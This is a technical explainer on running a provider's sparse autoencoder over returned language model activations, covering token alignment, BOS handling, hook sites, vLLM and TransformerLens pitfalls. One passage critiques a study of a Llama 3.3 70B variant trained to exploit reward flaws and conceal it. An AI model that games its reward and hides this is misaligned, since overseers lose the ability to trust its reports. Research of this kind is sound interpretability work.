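# Running a provider's sparse autoencoder on returned language model activations

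## What a supplied dictionary does with returned activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can describe, such as a language, a place name or a kind of bug in computer code. Training a dictionary is expensive, so many people use one that somebody else trained. Some also send their text to a provider instead of running the language model themselves, and work with what comes back. A provider is whoever supplies the internal states, the dictionary or the descriptions of its features.

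### From text to activations

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Many models expect an extra first token, the BOS (beginning of sequence) token, which only marks where the text begins.

The model then looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which handles each token separately. Each part computes something from the token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result back to it. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained dictionaries for several of Alibaba's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates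 and runs through 36 blocks.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that a model computes for one token at one place inside the network. The hook site is the exact tensor that the activation comes from. Reading the residual stream after every block of Qwen3-8B for a 500-token text gives 18,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

A single coordinate of an activation vector rarely has a meaning by itself. The usual explanation, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) adopts for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, is that models represent concepts as directions. These directions can outnumber the coordinates because they are only nearly perpendicular to one another. A dictionary is an attempt to recover them.

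### Encoding and decoding

Write x for an activation with n coordinates and M for the number of features, with M much larger than n. The encoder computes the feature values f, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations in this form. Other releases differ mainly in σ and in how they scale x beforehand.

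The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with x, plus its entry in the bias b_enc, and it measures how strongly x points along that row. W_dec has one column per feature. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's value, sums the results, and adds b_dec, a vector that is the same for every token.

The function σ sets most of the pre-activations to zero. Three versions are common:

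- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and replaces the negative ones with zero. Templeton and colleagues used it, with a penalty during training that pushed feature values towards zero.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The Qwen Team chose K = 50 or K = 100.
- JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. McDougall and colleagues learned a separate threshold for each feature.

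Under ReLU and JumpReLU, each feature depends only on its own pre-activation, but under TopK a feature can drop to zero just because other features grew larger. Users can't always tell from the training method which rule applies. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained with TopK, then switched to a JumpReLU threshold chosen so that K features are active on average. A user who applies plain TopK to those weights will get different feature values on many tokens.

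A dictionary with three features for a two-dimensional activation is small enough to work by hand. Take x = (3, 4) and these invented weights:

- encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8)
- b_enc = (−4, −3, 0)
- decoder columns equal to the encoder rows
- b_dec = (0.1, −0.2)

The three pre-activations are 3 − 4 = −1, 4 − 3 = 1, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The resulting feature activations depend on σ.

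| σ | Feature values f | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 1, 5) | (3.1, 4.8) | 0.65 |
| TopK with K = 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (3.1, 3.8) | 0.05 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds (0.5, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 5) | (3.1, 3.8) | 0.05 |

JumpReLU gives the same result as TopK here only because feature 2's pre-activation of 1 is below its threshold of 2. If that threshold were 0.5, the result would match the ReLU row.

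The arithmetic works for any vector with two coordinates, so an incorrect one produces no error message. If x arrived at half its proper scale, as (1.5, 2), ReLU would return (0, 0, 2.5), which halves feature 3 and sets feature 2 to zero. An activation from the wrong layer, or from another version of the model, can also produce feature values that look ordinary. A provider can help users catch these errors by publishing test vectors, which are sample inputs together with the token numbers, activations and feature values they should produce.

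A feature can also take high values on one concept and lower values on related ones, so Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page simplifies when it describes a feature as a detector that lights up when the model recognizes a specific concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose highest values nearly all fall on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, while its lower values fall on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges elsewhere. A feature label, the short text (usually written by a language model) that describes what a feature responds to, therefore tends to fit the high values better than the low ones.

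### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the number of non-zero features on a token, usually averaged over tokens. It is 2 in the ReLU row above and 1 in the others. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much the reconstruction misses:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation and E is the average over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 results from always predicting the mean. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was at most 0.35.

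Publishers do not all compute explained variance the same way. He et al. report an "explained variance" that divides the squared error by ‖x‖², without subtracting the mean. Suppose the squared error averages 0.65, the variance is 13, and the average of ‖x‖² is 25. The usual definition gives 95% and theirs gives 97.4% for the same dictionary and text.

A low FVU can also hide a large error because of massive activations, which have a few extremely large coordinates and typically occur at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces that direction scores well almost regardless of how it reconstructs the rest. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but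 left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The gap was far smaller in the published dictionaries they checked. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall FVU.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the outliers sit at the BOS token, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

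Some publishers keep these activations out of training. He et al. put a BOS token before every document and discarded its activations. The Qwen Team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. A dictionary trained this way still returns feature values at such positions, but its training gives a user no reason to trust them.

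### Who publishes dictionaries, and why people use them

The main reason to use someone else's dictionary is that training one takes so many activations. McDougall and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 activations and raised the sparsity penalty to full strength over the first 50,000 batches. That phase alone used more than 200 million activations for one dictionary at one hook site, and full runs can take billions. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a self-trained set on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used only 110 million tokens of code per dictionary.

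Retraining a dictionary also does not reproduce the same features. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Delisle and Tan, trained dictionaries on Llama-3-8B with identical data but different random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. Anyone who wants to use published labels, or look up a feature that a paper mentions by number, therefore needs the original dictionary's weights.

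Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with JumpReLU dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million features. Each model has one set for its base version and another for its instruction-tuned version, which is trained to follow requests.

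Alibaba followed in May 2026 with Qwen-Scope, which contains 14 groups of TopK dictionaries for the residual streams of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six of the seven are base models, which makes the release less useful for studying a deployed chatbot. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by providing dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

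OpenMOSS, a research group linked to Fudan University, released Llama Scope in 2024. It has 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. A quarter of them are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire launched a hosted service that, according to Longterm Wiki, gives access to features of models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

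### What the user can recompute

If the provider returns the activations and the dictionary's weights are available, the user can run the encoder and recompute everything in the worked example (feature values, reconstructions, L0 and FVU). These calculations don't show whether the activations came from the named model, at the stated hook site, on the text the user submitted. If the model is open-weight, the user can check that by running it.

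Other providers run the dictionary themselves and return only feature values. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, does this for Qwen-Scope. A visitor enters a text, and the site searches for the features that respond to it. With feature values alone, a user can compare texts and repeat a request to see whether the values are stable. The user can also count L0 if the service returns every non-zero value and not just the largest few. The user can't compute the reconstruction error, because that requires both x and x̂. If the provider published the decoder, the user could compute x̂ but would still lack x. Visitors to Neuronpedia can compute the error themselves, because both the Qwen models and their dictionaries are free to download.

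A provider may also return only labelled features, for example the words "Golden Gate Bridge" beside a sentence. The user then cannot recompute any numbers, but can still submit texts with and without mentions of the bridge and check whether the label is present or absent as expected. If this test fails, the user cannot tell whether the label is bad, the dictionary was attached at the wrong layer, or the provider tokenized the text incorrectly.

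### Closed models

As of early December 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to return activations to outside users through its API. *AlienLM* (2026), a paper on keeping prompts private from providers, describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which clients can run and fine-tune the model but cannot access its weights, gradients or activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, where the evaluator sees only outputs, as typical of current third-party evaluations.

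*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, potentially down to its weights. It argues that developers can reduce this risk by providing access through an API that keeps the parameters on their own servers, or by having evaluators work on site.

Developers train dictionaries on closed models for their own research. Templeton and colleagues built three for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. A comparison table by He and colleagues lists dictionaries of up to 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4.

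A few outside organizations now get more access to providers' models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Goodfire among four assessors and provides for a secure on-site environment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a passage from the announcement saying that Goodfire's researchers will analyze model internals. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. These agreements cover only selected organizations, and ordinary customers of either company still have no activations to encode.

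Most of the published evidence on supplied dictionaries therefore comes from open-weight models, where anyone can inspect both ends of the exchange. Applying it to a closed model means taking the provider's word for the steps that an outsider cannot repeat. With either kind of model, the following must come with the dictionary:

- model version
- hook site
- tokenization
- normalization
- activation function
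- precision
- test vectors

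## Matching the tokens, the chat format and the positions

Tokenization is the first thing to match, because an error there affects every later step. Attention makes the activation after any block depend on all the tokens before it. If a provider leaves out the BOS token, formats a chat differently or puts a hidden system prompt (standing instructions to the model) before the user's text, every later vector changes even though the visible words are the same.

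In a left-to-right language model, later tokens can't affect earlier activations. Two runs that begin with the same tokens should therefore give the same activations, apart from rounding, until their tokens first differ. If a user's activations disagree with those from a reference run, the user can find the first position where they diverge and check the token there.

### Token numbers

The provider should return the token IDs with the activations, because the user may get different tokens by tokenizing the text again. For example, a model can generate a word as two tokens when its own tokenizer would encode it as one. A string that looks like an end-of-text marker can also become one special token or several ordinary ones, depending on a software setting.

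The user also needs to compare the number of vectors with the number of tokens. A provider that discards the BOS activation returns one fewer vector than there are tokens. A generated reply may also lack a vector for its last token, because generation stopped before the model processed that token. If the user lines up the vectors with the wrong end of the token list, every feature is matched to a token one position away from the correct one. In one test, a shift of that size cut the correlation between feature values to 0.15–0.38.

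Position numbers are also unreliable for matching words between two versions of a text, because any added prefix shifts them. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more robust method, which records the target phrase's character span and takes the last non-special token that overlaps it. This method found the target in all 90,000 cases of one analysis.

### The BOS token

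If the model uses a BOS token, it should appear exactly once, at the start of the text. Duplicates commonly arise when a chat template already contains the BOS token and the tokenizer adds another. A user who has the token IDs can check for this by counting the BOS tokens.

A missing BOS token has different effects in different models. Delisle and Tan ran two models with and without it and measured the dominant direction's share of the variance. These are their results for texts of up to 128 tokens:

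| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BOS added | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BOS added | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Without a BOS token, dropping Llama's first position barely helps, which suggests that ordinary tokens now carry the outliers. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction nearly disappears instead. Because the symptom varies by model, checking the token numbers is a more reliable way to detect a missing BOS token.

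In the third row of the table, dropping position 0 of the array removed little of Gemma's dominant direction, while dropping special tokens by token ID removed most of it. Padding on the left would produce this pattern, because filler tokens would occupy position 0 in the shorter texts and move the BOS token to a later position. This explanation is a guess, since Delisle and Tan describe their training batches as padded on the right. Selecting the BOS token by ID works with padding on either side.

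### The chat template

A chat template turns a conversation into a single text. It adds special tokens that open and close each turn, the names of the roles, and sometimes a default system prompt when the user supplies none. The text may also end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The user needs the exact template and settings or, better, the complete list of token IDs that the model received.

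A provider may return only the positions that belong to the user's text. If the model normally has a massive activation at the first position, but the first returned vector has an ordinary norm, then something came before the user's text. It could be a BOS token or a system prompt of a thousand words, and the norm isn't enough to tell which.

Even with the right template, the dictionary may handle the template's tokens badly, because they rarely occur in the web text and books on which most dictionaries are trained. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, trained dictionaries for instruction-tuned models in three ways: on pretraining text joined and cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens, on chat data cut the same way, and on whole conversations processed one at a time with their templates. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the squared error on special tokens, converted from the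 logarithmic scale they report, was about 23 times as large with pretraining text as with whole conversations, and about 1.8 times as large with chat data in blocks.

Cutting training data into blocks matters because a block can contain unrelated documents, and tokens in a later document then attend to an earlier one. To rule out the effect of context length, Li and colleagues also limited whole conversations to 2,048 tokens, this time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The dictionary trained on blocks still had about six times the error on special tokens, and 1.5 times the error overall, compared with the one trained on whole conversations. For someone using a supplied dictionary, it makes sense to send each text separately and to be wary of feature values on template tokens unless the dictionary was trained on chats.

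### Context length and excluded positions

Many dictionaries are trained on short texts. He et al. cut each training document to 1,024 tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, their dictionaries' reconstruction error rose by 12% and L0 rose from 50 to 55. A user with long documents could reasonably accept this modest loss, but the resulting L0 isn't directly comparable with the published figure. To compare them, the user can rerun the test on texts of the training length.

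The user should also remove from the results any positions that the publisher excluded from training, but only after the model has run. For Llama Scope, these are the positions of the BOS and end-of-text tokens. The BOS token has to stay in the input so that later tokens can attend to it. McDougall and colleagues likewise computed their published metrics on sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked the padding, start and end tokens, so metrics that include those positions don't measure the same thing.

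Qwen-Scope is harder to match because the Qwen Team did not publish the cutoff for its norm filter. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations, or roughly one per 128-token text. At layer 30, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 removed about the same share, but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing. Ten times the median is a reasonable choice for this model, though a user should check how many tokens it removes at each layer.

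### A case with 5,245 active features

In a Hugging Face post, *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi described a run in which both the first position and the model version were wrong for the dictionary. The dictionary, from Gemma Scope, was made for layer 20 of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, but ShayanShamsi applied it to the instruction-tuned version. It had about 16,000 features and a stated L0 of 68. On the first token, 5,245 features were active, compared with between 56 and 155 on each of the other 82 tokens.

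These counts include only values above 1, whereas L0 counts every value above zero. The actual L0 values are therefore at least as high, and may be further from 68.

The highest L0 in this run comes from the first token. Gemma Scope's training excluded start tokens, so the dictionary never learned to encode a vector with such an extreme norm. Including that token raises the average L0 from about 105 to 167. The stated L0 of 68 excludes it, so 105 is the correct figure to compare, and it is still well above 68.

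Google's side replied that the mismatch came from using the instruction-tuned model, whose activations generally have higher norms and so make more features fire. Longer vectors push more pre-activations past fixed biases and thresholds. In the worked example's dictionary with ReLU, the activation (3, 4) makes two features active. Scaling it by 1.5 to (4.5, 6) gives pre-activations of 0.5, 3 and 7.5, so all three features are active. A TopK dictionary would have hidden the problem by returning at most K features on every token.

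The reply did not address the first token separately, and nobody in the thread ran the same text through the base model. That test would distinguish the causes, because the first token should still activate thousands of features while the others should fall to around 68. The user could also have used one of the dictionaries Google DeepMind had released that were trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

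### From base models to chat models

The Google reply linked to a 2024 experiment on this kind of transfer. Researchers trained separate dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using a middle layer of the residual stream and the same general text collection. They then replaced each model's activations with reconstructions from each dictionary and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. In Mistral's chat version, the base dictionary did almost as well as the chat dictionary but had a higher L0.

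That result excludes outliers. Both dictionaries failed on activations with extreme norms from the opposite model, so the researchers removed these before most of the tests. The outliers made up less than 1% of the tokens. In Mistral's chat version, 53% of them were BOS tokens and 46% were newlines, so removing only the BOS token would have missed nearly half. Transfer also failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much.

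Fine-tuning Mistral's base dictionary on another 5 million activations from the chat model fixed the outlier problem. With the outliers included, the dictionary then performed about as well as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million activations.

Later evidence suggests that transfer is least reliable at the last layer. He and colleagues found that their base dictionaries worked on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B except at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its dictionaries transferred well at five of the layers tested but not at the deepest.

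*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a Qwen-Scope dictionary trained on the base model to reconstruct activations from the last block of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. The dictionary explained on average only half of the variance over 549 items. Without the same measurement on the base model, it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from instruction tuning. For a rough comparison, Delisle and Tan's figures for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B-Base imply 72% to 76% after they removed the outliers. The features were still useful in the instruction-tuned model, where intervening on them flipped the outcome in all 30 cases of a causal test.

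An average can also hide damage to a direction the user cares about. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base Gemma Scope dictionaries with copies fine-tuned on chats. The model's prediction loss was similar with both, but the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed directions associated with refusing a request was 0.86 for the base dictionaries and 0.98 for the fine-tuned ones.

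Developers have also used dictionaries trained on base models with closed chat models. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and used it to encode conversations from post-trained versions. The open-weight results make a middle layer a sensible choice, but an outsider can't measure how well the dictionary transferred.

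Gemma Scope 2 avoids much of the problem. McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the corresponding base dictionary, then fine-tuned it on the Gemma models' own replies to prompts from two public chat datasets. These chat dictionaries are the better choice for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models.

### Which positions to pool

Many analyses need one set of feature values for a whole text, so the user has to combine, or pool, the values from many tokens. Because encoding is not linear, pooling before encoding and pooling after it can give different results. For example, if two tokens have activations (6, 0) and (0, 6), encoding each with the same three-feature ReLU dictionary gives (2, 0, 3.6) and (0, 3, 4.8), which average to (1, 1.5, 4.2). Averaging the activations first gives (3, 3), which encodes to (0, 0, 4.2). This loses features 1 and 2, each of which was active on one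 of the tokens. Users should therefore encode first and pool afterwards unless they have a reason not to.

The choice of tokens can determine whether an effect appears. An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit flaws in its training reward and to hide this. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that concealed the behavior and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the layer-50 activations over each reply and encoded the average with a public sparse autoencoder. By the researcher's count, 43 of 65,536 features differed between the two groups of replies after a correction for the number of tests. The effect disappeared when the researcher measured the whole conversation instead.

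Dilution explains at least part of this. Both conversations in a pair share a prompt, and since later tokens can't affect earlier ones, the prompt's activations are identical. If the prompt has 80 tokens and each reply has 20, averaging over all 100 shrinks the difference between the replies to a fifth. The published code also uses an unpaired statistical test, although the write-up describes a paired one. The unpaired test treats variation between prompts as noise, which makes a diluted difference even harder to detect.

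However, the comparison changed more than the pooling. The published code runs the model on each reply alone, without the prompt or chat template, so the activations differ from those the model would compute in the conversation. A cleaner test would run the full conversation through the model and pool only the reply's positions. The code also averages over every position, which with Llama's default tokenizer settings includes the BOS token. The activation vector at that token has a very large norm and contributes more to the average for a short reply than for a long one, so a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in features.

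The size of the finding is uncertain as well. One of the five features the write-up lists as significant has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the stated threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The researcher also ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which had not had the deceptive training. One feature's difference fell to about zero, but another's fell only by half, so that second difference must come at least partly from the wording of the replies.

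## Finding the exact point in the model the dictionary was trained on

Once the tokens match, the user has to read the activations from the hook site the publisher used in training. A label such as "layer 12" identifies one transformer block at best. Each block computes many vectors per token, and several have the same length.

### The tensors in one block

Gemma 3 is a useful example because its blocks contain more normalization steps than most, and McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every block. The normalization is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If r is the residual stream entering a block, the block computes:

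z = heads(Norm₁(r))

r_mid = r + Norm₂(W_O z)

u = Norm₃(r_mid)

r_out = r_mid + Norm₄(MLP(u))

Each attention head produces a short vector, and z is all of these joined end to end. The matrix W_O then projects z to the width of the residual stream.

| Tensor | Symbol | Gemma Scope 2 dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | r | none |
| Heads' outputs, concatenated | z | attention SAE |
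| Attention output after projection, before its norm | W_O z | none |
| Attention output after its norm | Norm₂(W_O z) | none |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | r_mid | none |
| MLP input after its norm | u | transcoder (input) |
| MLP output before its norm | MLP(u) | none |
| MLP output after its norm | Norm₄(MLP(u)) | MLP SAE |
| Residual stream after the block | r_out | residual-stream SAE |

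McDougall and colleagues count layers from zero. Layer 0 is the first block after the embedding layer, so layer 12 is the thirteenth block.

The attention site is easy to get wrong because "attention output" usually means the vector after W_O, and z comes before it. In the Hugging Face Transformers library, z is the input to `o_proj`. In TransformerLens, a library for reading a model's internals, it is `hook_z` (for example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*). That tensor has a separate axis for the heads, so the user has to flatten it, head by head, into one vector.

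It is also easy to take the wrong tensor at the MLP site. In Hugging Face's Gemma 3 code, the MLP module returns MLP(u), but these SAEs need the output of the norm after it, `post_feedforward_layernorm`. The same module name can also refer to different norms in different model families. In Gemma 3, `post_attention_layernorm` is Norm₂, which acts on the attention output. Llama has no Norm₂ or Norm₄, and in the Llama code of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, `post_attention_layernorm` is the norm before the MLP, so its output is u.

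### What a transcoder needs

An SAE needs only one tensor, because its input is also its target. A transcoder needs two, because it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It uses u to compute the features, and the MLP's output for the same token to compute the error. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features are linear.

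Feeding a transcoder the raw residual stream gives wrong values. Suppose r_mid = (3, 4) and the norm's learned weights are 1. The root mean square is about 3.54, so u is about (0.85, 1.13). The three-feature ReLU encoder from the earlier worked example returns (0, 0, 1.41) for u but (0, 1, 5) for r_mid. A user can compute u from r_mid and the norm's weights but can't recover r_mid from u, because (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same u.

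McDougall and colleagues define the transcoders' target only as the MLP's output. Their MLP SAEs use that output after Norm₄, so it is the natural first candidate for the transcoders too. A user can compute the error against the output before and after Norm₄ and see which fits.

Some of the transcoders also have a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the input to the prediction:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip u

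The user then needs u, as well as the feature values and the transcoder's weights, to compute the prediction.

Gemma Scope 2 contains two types of dictionary that use several layers at once as input. For Gemma 3 4B, the crosscoders use the residual stream after blocks 9, 17, 22 and 29. The cross-layer transcoders, which exist only for the 270M and 1B models, use the MLP inputs of every block. A provider that returns one layer at a time can still supply these inputs, but the activations for all the layers must come from the same text.

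Many providers return only the residual stream between blocks, which doesn't contain u or the MLP's output. Subtracting r from r_out gives the sum of the attention and MLP contributions, which can't be separated from that sum alone. If the model is open-weight, the user can instead run the block again from r. The `start_at_layer` option in TransformerLens' `HookedTransformer` does this for supported models. It requires r for every token in the text, including the BOS token.

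### One site under several names

The residual stream after block 12 has a different name or index in each of the common tools. The table also shows the last of Qwen3-8B's 36 blocks, because the model's final norm comes right after it.

| Where the user reads it | Output of block 12 | Output of Qwen3-8B's last block | Final norm applied to the last block's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, older name | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.35.hook_resid_post` | no |
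| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.12.hook_out` | `blocks.35.hook_out` | no |
| Hugging Face module hook | output of `model.layers[12]` | output of `model.layers[35]` | no |
| Hugging Face `hidden_states` | `hidden_states[13]` | `hidden_states[36]` | depends on the model |
| vLLM extraction | layer ID 13 | layer ID 36 | no |

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* pairs the older names with the new ones. Examples in the *Usage Guide* for SAELens, a library for loading and running dictionaries, apply the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary at `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` and to the output of `model.layers[12]`. This confirms that the first and third rows match. If a Hugging Face block returns a tuple, the residual stream is its first item. If the user loads the model with its next-token output layer, the path becomes `model.model.layers[12]`.

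According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the `hidden_states` list starts with the embeddings and then has one entry per layer, so `hidden_states[12]` is the output of block 11, counting from zero. Some models normalize the last hidden state before returning it, so a module hook is safer for a dictionary trained on the last block. An unwanted final norm can also make a last-layer dictionary reconstruct badly, so it is worth ruling out before blaming instruction tuning.

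vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* gives the index of the last block only. The ID for that block's output equals the number of layers, and the output has not gone through the final norm. Counting back, ID 13 is the output of block 12. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* supports this reading. Its comparison found 37 hidden-state positions in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 blocks, and the extra position would be the embeddings.

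In TransformerLens, the `stop_at_layer` option stops the model before the specified layer runs, so a user who wants the output of block 12 has to set it to 13.

A hook name can also be ambiguous. The *Model Structure* page lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. Both have the same shape, but the second also includes the residual stream that entered the block. In a Llama-type model, a user can check which one they have by adding the MLP's output to it. If the sum matches the block's output, they have the residual stream after attention.

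### Activations from vLLM

Providers have good reason to use vLLM, because they would lose its speed and its support for large models spread over several GPUs if they switched to Hugging Face Transformers. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had a built-in way to extract hidden states, mainly for training draft models, which are small models that predict a larger model's next tokens. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that vLLM already passes hidden states to draft models, so the feature adds a dummy draft model that only stores them, and a connector then writes them to disk.

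The activations from four layers of Qwen3-8B for a text of 8,000 tokens take up 268 MB at 16 bits per number, so vLLM returns a file path instead of the numbers. A remote user needs the provider to send the file.

The file contains two arrays, the token IDs and the hidden states, and neither records which layers the provider requested. In Schmitt-Ulms' example the layer IDs are 3, 18, 33 and 36, so index 1 of the layer axis holds ID 18, the output of block 17. The draft-model launch script in vLLM's documentation picks layers automatically if the provider doesn't specify any. For Qwen3-8B it picks IDs 2, 18, 33 and 36, the outputs of blocks 1, 17, 32 and 35. Without the list of IDs, a user could easily apply a dictionary for block 18 to the output of block 17.

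The file may also leave out the model's reply. The first versions saved only the prompt's hidden states. In the current documentation, the option `include_output_tokens` adds the reply but is off by default. With an older version, the provider can submit the prompt and reply together as a new prompt, preferably as token IDs.

Providers who write their own hooks for vLLM have to add two tensors to get a Llama block's output. The block returns the MLP's output and the residual stream from before the MLP separately, and the next block adds them. Code written for Hugging Face takes the first item of the returned tuple, which on vLLM is only the MLP's output. That tensor has the same width as the residual stream the user wanted, so checking its shape won't catch the error.

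The built-in extraction covers only the residual stream between blocks, so it can't supply inputs for attention SAEs, MLP SAEs or transcoders. vLLM-Lens, an open-source plugin, also works only with the residual stream for now. DMI, another capture tool for vLLM, covers more sites, including the heads' outputs before W_O, the MLP's inputs and outputs, and both sides of each norm. In its developers' comparison on Qwen3-4B, DMI captured about 438 tensors per forward pass. A provider that offers activations from inside a block probably uses a tool like this or its own modified code, and it's worth asking which.

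### Libraries that change activations

The right hook can still return the wrong activations, because some libraries change a model's weights when they load it. TransformerLens's older loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, does this by default to make the model easier to analyze. The changed model assigns the same probabilities to the next token, apart from rounding, but some of its activations are different.

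| Processing step | What it does | Tensors it changes |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | moves a norm's learned weights into the next linear layer | normalized inputs of attention and the MLP, such as u |
| `center_writing_weights` | removes the mean from everything a component adds to the residual stream | residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| `fold_value_biases` | moves a constant from each head into the attention layer's output bias | concatenated heads, z |
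| `center_unembed` | removes the mean from the final output matrix | none inside a block |

Centering matters most for residual-stream dictionaries. It does not change the predictions of models such as GPT-2, which use LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean from its input anyway. But a dictionary reads the vector before that subtraction. In the worked example, centering turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), and the ReLU feature values change from (0, 1, 5) to (0, 0, 0.1). The example exaggerates the effect because the mean is one of only two directions. In a real model it is one of thousands, though the activation's component along it can still be large.

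RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the same step would change the predictions of Gemma, Llama or Qwen. HookedTransformer skips it for such models, which leaves their residual stream unchanged, but `fold_ln` still changes the input a transcoder would receive.

SAELens' developers recommend `from_pretrained_no_processing` when loading a model into HookedTransformer, because most SAEs are trained on raw activations and the default processing may break them. If the publisher trained an SAE on processed activations, the user has to apply the same processing.

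The defaults have since changed. On April 17, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's raw weights. The old loader still processes them. Two users can therefore both report "TransformerLens, block 12" and have different vectors, so they need to name the loading function and its settings, not just the version number.

With the new loader, a user can still turn the processing on by accident. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behavior, including the changes to the weights. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the older hook names work only after this call, but according to the migration guide, they are available from the start. A user whose dictionary lists an older name might enable the mode just to find the hook. Calling it with `no_processing=True` makes the names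 available without changing the weights. If the user has already processed the weights, only reloading the model will restore them.

Compatibility mode also makes `hook_mlp_in` return the residual stream before the norm in most models. Despite the hook's name, this isn't the input that a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder expects. With raw weights, `ln2.hook_out`, the output of the norm before the MLP, is the better choice.

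### Why a wrong site raises no error

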